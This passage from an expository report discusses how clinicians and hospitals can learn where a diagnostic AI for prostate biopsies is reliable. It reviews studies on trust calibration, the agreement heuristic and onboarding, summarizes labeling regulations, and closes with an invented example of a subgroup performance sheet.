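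That study measured a difference in disease, not the accuracy of an AI, so a hospital shouldn't count on the same saving. Favoring uncertain cases could make the AI's confident mistakes harder to find, because cases where the AI is confident would rarely be selected. Each confident mistake found would then have to represent many others, which would make the estimate unstable.

### Learning where the AI works by using it

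Clinicians who skip formal sampling and rely on ordinary use can be slow to learn the AI's strengths. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an economic explanation. Its model covers generative AI in general and places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. At distance s from one end of a gap of length X between neighboring points, its expected squared error is s(X − s)/X, which is zero at either end and largest in the middle.

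Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. In the same way, a test that samples every gap equally can make the AI look more reliable than it is for users, who encounter the wide gaps more often. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance.

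The size of this effect depends on the assumption that tasks are spread evenly along the line. If 80% of a hospital's patients fell on the 2-meter spans, perhaps because the developers had trained the AI mainly on common diseases, the average span length across patients would be only 3.2 meters. A random audit doesn't need this assumption, because it samples cases in proportion to how often they occur in the clinic.

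Gans then considers a user who tests the AI wherever its reliability is most uncertain. After an initial period of t₀ checks, the largest remaining uncertainty after t checks is at most:

4 × σ² × γ / (t − t₀)

Here σ² is the noise in a single check, and γ is the most information t checks could give about the AI's reliability across all tasks. Because γ also grows with t, the bound on uncertainty falls more slowly than 1/t. For one very uneven pattern of reliability that the model allows, halving the bound takes about four times as many checks if reliability depends on one feature of the task, and about 64 times as many if it depends on five.

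Gans calls this result "a speed limit on mastery", though it guarantees that uncertainty will fall at least this fast and does not prove that faster learning is impossible. It also shows why experience with one narrow task can be a good guide to the AI's performance, while experience with varied cases is not.

### The abstention trap

Cautious users may stop learning altogether. In the model, they rely on the AI only for tasks they are confident it handles safely, and they get feedback only on those tasks. If a new version improves on tasks they avoid, they don't see the improvement and continue to avoid them. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Users can more easily discover improvements on tasks close to those they already give the AI, because good results on their current tasks make similar ones look safer.

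The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each check gives a noisy but direct measurement of the AI's reliability on that task.
- Users expect similar tasks to have similar reliability, and describe their uncertainty with a particular statistical model (a Gaussian process).
- Experience with one task reveals nothing about tasks beyond a fixed distance.
- A new version is never worse than the old one on any task.

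The first assumption is too optimistic for most diagnostic work, because clinicians may never learn the correct answer. The last assumption may overstate how wasteful avoidance is. An update to diagnostic software can make it worse at some tasks, and a clinician who stays cautious would then be protecting patients.

The model's limit on learning speed assumes that users can test the AI wherever its reliability is least certain, even on tasks where testing may be unsafe. Gans acknowledges that this assumption fails in high-stakes settings. A pathologist shouldn't sign out an AI's diagnosis that is probably worse than their own to learn how reliable the AI is, because that puts the patient at risk for the hospital's benefit. A trial with ethical review may be justified if it is truly uncertain which reader is better.

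A hospital can avoid the trap by recording the AI's answer without acting on it, an option not included in the model. In silent reading, also called shadow reading, the software reads every case while clinicians work as usual, without seeing its output before the report is final. The hospital can then verify cases from every task, including those for which nobody yet trusts the AI. Silent reading cannot show how clinicians would respond to the AI's advice, and the hospital still needs a plan for contacting patients whose cancer was missed.

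Silent reading also works on archived slides, which is the most practical way to avoid the 39-year wait. The department that reads 3,000 biopsies a year would have about 700 from hormone-treated men in less than five years of records. It could run the software on all 700 and compare the results with the original reports. At the same rate of disagreement, it would have about 56 discordant cases to verify.

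## What clinicians conclude from their own experience with an AI

A pathologist who uses an AI every day will form an opinion of it long before the hospital has verified enough discordant cases to test that opinion. The opinion may rest on a few memorable failures, or on how often the software's answer matches the pathologist's own. Most studies of how people form such opinions tested students and online volunteers, who answered quiz questions or made quick visual judgments. Fewer experiments have tested clinicians, who showed some of the same weaknesses.

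### Lay people who find out the answers

Lay people can learn where an AI fails if they quickly find out whether each decision was right and if the failures follow a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to spot defective objects with an AI's advice. The workers did worse at learning where the AI failed when the rule involved more visible features, or when the AI failed on only some of the objects that fitted the rule. By the same logic, a pathologist should find it easier to learn that an AI is wrong on every folded slide than that it is wrong on a third of folded slides from the older scanner.

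People can also learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 online participants judge whether an AI had correctly picked the more common color in a cloud of dots. The colors were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and on feedback after each trial about whether they had judged the AI correctly. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants had not learned the pattern by the end.

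A pathologist might similarly learn to give less weight to the AI's confidence for one subgroup of patients. But one who sees 24 biopsies a year from hormone-treated men would need about two years to see 50, even if the laboratory verified every one. The signal in the experiment was also unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

### Lay people who don't

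*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people never learn the correct answers. Undergraduates first answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then got advice on five of the questions from an AI that the researchers had told which answer to support. The AI was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always supported a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

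Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Told the answer after each question? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
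| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the answers relied much more on the AI if it had been right before. Among those who didn't, the AI's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. Among students who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 90% of those it had previously advised correctly and 89% of those it had misled.

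The students without feedback noticed some bad advice. When the AI disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting a wrong answer did not make them more cautious on the fifth question. Similarly, a pathologist might overrule the AI on a slide where its mistake is obvious and still trust it as much as before on the next doubtful slide.

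Feedback can also do harm. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the AI proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of when the AI disagreed. In a clinic, the four successes could be ordinary biopsies and the fifth case a biopsy from a hormone-treated man. Knowing that the AI has done well overall can make a clinician more likely to accept its errors in the subgroup where it does badly, unless the feedback includes cases from that subgroup.

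Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI tends to start high and fall when people see errors. Confirmed successes may also raise it, since 67% in the table is well above 38%. Most diagnostic software displays a label or a highlighted area without an argument, so the results for hints probably better indicate how strongly it would sway a clinician. The students given hints were harder to persuade, but they too considered the AI's record only when they knew the answers.

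### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Without the true answers, people can still compare the AI's answers with their own. *Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain when this works. Suppose a clinician with accuracy a and an AI with accuracy b answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

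agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A clinician who is 70% accurate will agree with an AI that is 90% accurate on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases. An AI that copies all the clinician's answers, including the errors, will agree with the clinician on every case.

| AI | AI's accuracy | Agreement with the clinician | Clinician's accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the clinician's errors | 70% | 100% | 70% |
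| Makes unrelated errors | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 90% | 66% | 95% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Clinicians who judge AIs by how often the AIs agree with them will prefer one that copies their diagnoses to any other, including one that is always right. The copying AI is also the least useful, because its agreement is no evidence of whether the clinician is right. Among AIs whose errors are unrelated to the clinician's, judging by agreement does rank the better AI higher.

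Clinicians who knew their own accuracy could work backward from the agreement rate:

b = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

A clinician who agrees with the AI on 66% of cases and knows that their own accuracy is 70% would calculate 0.36 / 0.40 and correctly conclude that the AI is 90% accurate. If the same clinician overconfidently believed that their own accuracy was 95%, they would calculate 0.61 / 0.90, or 68%, and wrongly conclude that the AI is less accurate than they are.

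People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them can do better by giving more weight to the cases they feel sure about, since they are usually right more often on those. The AI then loses more trust when it disagrees with a confident answer than when it disagrees with a guess. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It fails when the person is confident but wrong and the AI makes the same mistake.

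In one of their experiments, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, with difficulty set so that they were right about 70% of the time. Virtual human advisers then gave their opinions. The researchers designed one adviser to be about 80% accurate but to agree with participants on only 60% of trials, and another to be 60% accurate but to agree on 80%. By design, participants were right about 92% of the time when the accurate adviser agreed with them and 69% of the time when the agreeable adviser did, which is slightly lower than with no advice.

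Participants who got feedback on their answers said they trusted accurate advisers more, though whether an adviser agreed with them still swayed them too. Participants without feedback said they trusted advisers who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the trust they reported. But accuracy did have some influence on how far they changed their answers. A survey of pathologists might therefore make their judgment look worse than a record of what they did would.

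Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same tendency with AI advice. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones that most people predict confidently, and each worker saw one of three models' predictions for them. All three models were 70% accurate, but they agreed with the workers' own predictions 45%, 67% or 90% of the time. The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. Workers whose model had agreed with them 90% of the time followed this advice more often than those whose model had agreed 45% of the time, even when the advice was wrong.

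In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 predictions. Workers then relied more on a model with 80% accuracy than on one with 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. An overall accuracy figure can therefore correct people's tendency to trust an AI because it agrees with them, but it doesn't show which subgroups the AI handles badly.

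Agreement does not always affect how much people rely on an algorithm. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. The algorithm agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of ten hard cases, but the amount of agreement had little effect on how much participants relied on it later. Unlike Lu and Yin, Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on hard cases and told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated. Either difference could explain the result, and the first would fit the idea that agreement matters mainly when people feel sure of their own answer.

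Clinicians are most at risk of misjudging the AI on subgroups where they share its blind spot. Suppose a pathologist and the AI both tend to overlook cancer that hormone treatment has shrunk. They will often agree on biopsies from treated men, and the pathologist may conclude that the AI is especially good at reading them. Pathologists surveyed in Articulate Pro said that the AI's grade usually matched their own, but this is weak evidence that either grade was right.

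### Assuming that one strength implies another

People also fill gaps in their experience by generalizing from one task to another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers had matched the AIs to the people topic by topic, so both had similar strengths and weaknesses.

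Workers who saw no scores expected the AI to get three more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores learned something about individual topics, but they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's. When one of the weaker AIs scored lower overall than they had expected, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, even math and video games, where their first estimates had been too low. By the last round, their estimates still differed less between topics than the AI's real scores did.

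Some of this caution is reasonable, for the same reason that partial pooling is. But workers pulled their estimates for different topics closer together for AIs than for people, although performance varied between topics by similar amounts for both. A pathologist who makes the same mistake might see an AI find tiny cancers and assume that it also grades them well, or trust its detection less after it gives several inaccurate grades. The system that Saraf and colleagues tested was much better at detection than at grading, so either conclusion would be wrong.

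Another mistake is to assume that the cases people find hard are also hard for an AI. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, summarize two studies of large language models that suggest people make this mistake. Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed people how a person or a language model had done on one task and asked them to predict performance on another. Their predictions were good for humans but poor for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to a model even where those ideas don't fit.

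If pathologists do the same, they will check the AI most carefully on slides they find difficult themselves and less carefully on easy ones. Three of the cancers that Blilie and colleagues' model missed were high-grade and easy for both reviewers to recognize, so this would have been the wrong approach for them. Pathologists could also dismiss a correct alert on a tiny cancer because finding it seems too hard for software.

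An AI's failures on easy tasks might also put people off more than its failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Each participant saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.

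More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The easy failures lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. Earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite, including one by Raux and Dreyfuss, also found that people rate a system as less accurate after it fails at something easy. The same mistake may therefore affect what people say about an AI differently from how much they use it.

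The main comparison used each person's average bid, so it doesn't show whether participants bid more for the diagrams the tool could draw. For a clinician, recognizing which cases the AI handles well is more important than judging its overall performance. A pathologist who sees the AI fail on folded tissue should rely on it less for slides with folds and about as much as before for the rest.

### Experiments on clinicians

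*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether clinicians could spot an AI that was biased toward one diagnosis for a particular kind of patient. The study's 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI's predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

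Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. With these explanations, a biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations may have helped a little or not at all, since the 95% interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

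A rule such as "always diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80" is the sort of simple, consistent pattern that the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study could learn. But each clinician saw only nine cases, few of them with a biased prediction, so they had little chance to discover it. The experiment is a good model of a clinician's first encounters with a biased AI, and it suggests that a heat map is a poor substitute for knowing how the AI performs in each patient group.

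Pathologists may be more easily swayed by an AI's mistakes when those resemble their own. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then while seeing an AI's estimate. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that aligned with their own initial errors. Suppose the true figure is 30% and a pathologist first estimates 45%. An AI estimate of 50% would then influence the pathologist more than an estimate of 10%, although both are 20 points off.

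This resembles the agreement heuristic, but within a single case. An expert who thinks the answer is about 45% can reasonably find 50% more believable than 10%. But this is harmful if a laboratory treats the AI as an independent check, because the check is weakest where the pathologist and the AI err in the same direction. In a subgroup where both tend to overestimate, the AI would make the pathologist more confident in the wrong figure.

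The experiments so far do not show whether clinicians would correct their beliefs if they saw what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, let physicians see these outcomes in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

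The labels were meaningless. In Experiment 1 the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in Experiment 2 it did not work at all. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
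| 1 | Less sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow the labels noticeably more than the others.

In Experiment 1, the physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI had labeled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To a physician who noticed only which patients got better, the AI's false labels would have looked correct. The right comparison was between treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

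That explanation does not work for Experiment 2, where 70% of patients recovered whatever their label or treatment. To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients. The average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few for a precise estimate, but the small number doesn't justify an average effectiveness rating of 68. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective. They may have credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

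Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the results don't show that physicians trust an AI's labels more than anyone else's. Learning whether a treatment works is also harder than learning whether a diagnosis was right, because it requires a comparison with untreated patients.

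The same difficulty arises in diagnosis when only some patients get a further test (partial verification) and the AI influences which ones. Doctors who biopsy more of the patients an AI marks as high risk will find more cancers among them, even if the AI's labels are worthless.

### How far the lay results apply

The physicians in these two experiments behaved much like members of the public in an earlier version of the task by the same researchers. That is direct evidence that medical training does not prevent this mistake, at least in a task where physicians cannot use their medical knowledge. They may do better when they can use it. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, wrong AI advice made lay people less accurate but left physicians about as accurate as before.

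The evidence for the agreement heuristic is weaker. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study showed something similar on individual images, but the study as summarized doesn't establish that they came to trust the AI more in general. Lu and Yin urge caution about extending their results to experts making high-stakes decisions. None of the clinician experiments described here tested for false generalization. A hospital could do so by asking pathologists to estimate the AI's accuracy at detection and at grading, then comparing their estimates with the verified results.

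Experience with AI may not be enough to correct these beliefs. In a study by He and colleagues, people predicted an AI's choices in economic problems, such as how much risk to take, and their predictions leaned toward their own choices. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The result is only suggestive for diagnosis, because these problems have no correct answer, whereas clinicians sometimes get feedback on whether a diagnosis was correct.

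The more accurate clinicians are, the better they can judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment answered only 49% of the initial questions correctly, so their own answers were almost useless for judging the AI. The answers of a pathologist who is 94% accurate are a much better guide. If the errors are unrelated, that pathologist will agree with an AI that is 97% accurate on 91% of cases and with one that is 90% accurate on 85%, so the better AI would stand out over thousands of cases.

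In a small subgroup, a year's experience would not reliably show which AI is better. Among 24 biopsies from hormone-treated men in a year, the pathologist would expect about two disagreements with the better AI and between three and four with the worse one. Chance could easily reverse that order, and the pathologist could base their view on a single memorable disagreement.

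## Telling clinicians where the AI is stronger and weaker

Pathologists who learn about an AI only by using it can misjudge it for years, so a hospital that has measured where the AI is stronger should tell them. Researchers have tried this with practice cases, written rules and short notes on the screen. Most of the experiments used online workers, but a team at Google worked with pathologists on an AI for prostate biopsies.

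### What pathologists ask for

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate biopsies. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted information about the AI's known strengths and limitations, its point of view (for example, whether it tends to grade severely) and what its developers had optimized it for. They compared this to knowing the habits of a colleague whose second opinion they seek.

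In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) tried to turn these requests into onboarding, meaning training before first use. Pathologists wanted to know how the AI handled difficult subtypes and damaged tissue, but the developers had collected labels only for grade and could not answer until experts had labeled the images again.

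Accuracy figures did not help much either, because the pathologists didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. They also wanted the figures arranged differently. An accuracy table usually starts from the true grade and gives, for example, the share of Grade Group 1 cancers that each reader graded correctly. But a pathologist at work doesn't know the true grade, so it is more useful to know how often a tumor that looks like Grade Group 2 to the pathologist turns out to be something else.

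The team found that the AI was especially good at telling Grade Group 1 from Grade Group 2, where general pathologists tended to grade too high. They made it a rule that pathologists who are unsure between the two should carefully consider the AI's answer if it is Grade Group 1.

Twenty pathologists received the training, then graded biopsies with and without the AI and got a short reminder each week for eight weeks. Seventeen gave feedback afterward, and nine of them mentioned the rule. With the AI, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the figures were 71% and 69%. This is encouraging, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and pathologists who remember their training may be more attentive. The study had no untrained group. The rule applies only to that AI and may not suit another, such as the one Saraf and colleagues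 tested, which often graded too high.

### Teaching by example

With many possible practice cases, someone has to choose the few that teach the most. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose a method based on a simple model of learning. People start with a habit, such as using the AI only when they feel unsure. Each practice case changes that habit for similar cases, and if a new case resembles several practice cases, the closest ones count most. The selection works as follows:

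1. For each case with a known answer, record whether the person or the AI is expected to do better.
2. Try each case as a lesson, with broader and narrower definitions of "similar", and calculate how many errors the learner would then make on the whole set.
3. Keep the combination that removes the most errors, as long as enough of the similar cases have the same best choice.
4. Repeat until there are enough lessons.

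If the best choice is the same for every case within a lesson, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of lessons. For example, if an untrained pathologist would make 100 errors and the best nine lessons would reduce that to 40, the nine lessons chosen this way would leave at most 62. The guarantee applies only to the cases used to select the lessons, and only to learners who behave as the model assumes.

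The method also requires data on where people make mistakes. In simulations with 30 lessons, learners finished 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. The gap barely grew when the researchers left out the learner's initial habit, but it rose to 13.5 points when they left out the learner's error rates. A hospital therefore needs a local comparison before it can choose lessons this way.

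The main experiment used 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine selected lessons. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule for when to use the AI. Another 50 had no lessons but, unlike the taught workers, could see the AI's answer during the test.

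The lessons made no clear difference overall. Taught workers averaged 58.2 and untaught workers 57.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measured how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The taught workers did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Seeing the AI's answer may have given the untaught workers an advantage on the questions left to the AI.

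Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, saying the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. Workers with the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. The higher scorers may have been better at the task anyway, but the result suggests that many people need someone to state the rules for them.

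### Teaching by rule

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, use software to find the rules and write them in plain language:

1. Collect cases with the correct answer, the AI's answer, people's unaided answers and a record of when people chose to use the AI.
2. Convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases.
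3. Search for a region of similar cases where using the AI more, or ignoring it more, would prevent the most errors. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases should favor the same choice.
4. Repeat the search, counting only errors that the earlier regions would not already prevent.
5. Give a language model descriptions of cases inside and outside each region, and ask it to describe what sets the region apart.
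6. Find the outside case that best fits this description and the inside case that fits it worst, then ask for a better description. Repeat as needed.

In one example, the region held pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model included that detail.

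In the training, people first tried a case from each region and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the rule, the human and AI accuracy in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had got wrong. The researchers tested the training on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Most groups had about 50 online workers.

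| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice on when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, training and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training significantly improved accuracy at spotting traffic lights but not at answering exam questions. On-screen advice did not clearly help in either task. One likely reason training had different results is that people and the AI were equally accurate at spotting traffic lights, so there was much to gain from knowing which to trust. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points more accurate than people, and its written explanations often showed when it was unsure. Cancer detection in biopsies is closer to the traffic light task, since pathologists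 and AIs have similar overall accuracy.

It is less clear whether the written rules caused the improvement. A simpler course, with regions from another method and no written rules, brought people to 80.4% on traffic lights. The gap between that and the 82.6% with written rules could easily be chance. The software was also poor at recovering regions that the researchers had built into test data, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A hospital that used such software would need to check each rule on new cases before teaching it.

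### Short descriptions on the screen

A hospital can also skip the training and show a note when a case belongs to a group that the AI handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers on three tasks. Each worker classified 30 items alone, with an AI, or with an AI and notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

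The AI was a mock-up that was right on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% and 20% of items in two groups where it was weak. The notes appeared only for those two groups.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and notes, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
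| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) |

People with notes were not significantly more accurate on any task than people who had the AI without notes, but with about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. People were already about 90% accurate on the satellite images, so the AI had little room to improve their accuracy.

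The notes helped most when people could do the task themselves. Workers who had only the AI often accepted its mistakes about woodpeckers, while those who also saw the notes did better. The notes didn't clearly help with the groups of hotel reviews where the AI was weak, probably because people didn't know what to do with the warning. Reversing the AI's answer each time would have made them right on 80% of reviews in the weaker group.

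These workers had little expertise and nothing serious at stake. The researchers had told them that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. A similar note might work better in a laboratory, because a pathologist who sees a warning can reexamine the slide or order immunohistochemistry (IHC), but the study did not test that.

### What manufacturers disclose

A hospital that wants to write such a note can start with the product's label. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that labels for AI-enabled devices give performance by site, by equipment, and by patient characteristics such as age, sex, race and disease severity. It also recommends a confidence interval for every estimate and, if users can choose between thresholds, subgroup results for each threshold. The label should list known limitations, such as training data with few patients who had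 a rare form of the disease. Developers can choose to include a model card, which briefly summarizes how they built and tested the model.

The guidance is not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, a group of guidances FDA planned to publish only as resources permitted. The figures the guidance recommends also describe the AI alone, so even a complete label would not show whether the AI or the pathologist is better at reading biopsies from hormone-treated men.

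The EU AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk AI to state how well it performs for specific groups of people, where appropriate. This requirement does not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. EU rules for diagnostic tests already require manufacturers to state clinical performance, such as sensitivity and specificity. In 2021, the UK regulator MHRA, the US FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles, which include telling users how a model performs in appropriate subgroups.

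A separate US rule covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It may not cover a biopsy AI that a laboratory buys separately. Under the rule, developers must disclose 31 items about how they built, tested and maintain each tool, as The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains. Users must be able to open a plain-language version of this information from the software, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

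In December 2025 the US government proposed removing these model card requirements, partly because of a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The Regulatory Review still described the change as a proposal in August 2026. The experience of Cai and colleagues suggests that clinicians may get little from a list of figures, but without the requirements, hospitals would lose information they could use to write something more helpful.

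FDA's public summaries of AI medical devices rarely include information about demographic subgroups. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed 130 devices and found that 17 of the summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that 3.6% of the summaries for 692 devices reported patients' race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may give customers more detail than they publish, so it is worth asking before buying.

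### A one-page sheet

A hospital that has run its own comparison can fit the results on one page. Here is an example for an invented biopsy AI.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 3.1, default threshold |
| Date of sheet | December 1, 2026 |
| Cases | 1,520 archived biopsies from 2021 to 2025, chosen at random within each patient group |
| Reference standard | IHC for detection; for grading, three pathologists who saw neither earlier answer |

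| Task | Earlier hormone treatment? | Verified cases | AI correct (95% interval) | Pathologists correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer | No | 800 cancers | 97% (96–98) | 94% (92–95) |
| Finding cancer | Yes | 160 cancers | 80% (73–85) | 90% (84–94) |
| Recognizing benign biopsies | No | 500 benign | 94% (92–96) | 96% (94–97) |
| Recognizing benign biopsies | Yes | 60 benign | 90% (80–95) | 93% (84–97) |
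| Telling Grade Groups 1–2 from 3–5 | No | 300 cancers | 82% (77–86) | 89% (85–92) |
| Telling Grade Groups 1–2 from 3–5 | Yes | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown |

The next table rearranges the detection results as the pathologists at Google asked, starting from what a pathologist knows when reading the slide.

| Earlier hormone treatment? | Pathologist's answer | AI's answer | Biopsies | Actually cancer |
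|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Benign | Cancer | 66 | 42 (64%) |
| No | Cancer | Benign | 32 | 18 (56%) |
| No | Benign | Benign | 462 | 6 (1%) |
| Yes | Benign | Cancer | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Yes | Cancer | Benign | 25 | 22 (88%) |
| Yes | Benign | Benign | 61 | 10 (16%) |

The bottom of the page turns these figures into instructions:

- If you and the AI disagree about whether a biopsy contains cancer, order IHC or ask a colleague.
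- If the patient has had hormone treatment, consider IHC even when you and the AI both think the biopsy is benign.
- If your grade and the AI's fall on opposite sides of the line between Grade Groups 2 and 3, ask a colleague to grade the case without seeing either answer. The pathologist was right in 39 of 57 such disagreements.
- If a task or patient group is not on this page, assume that nobody here has tested the AI on it.

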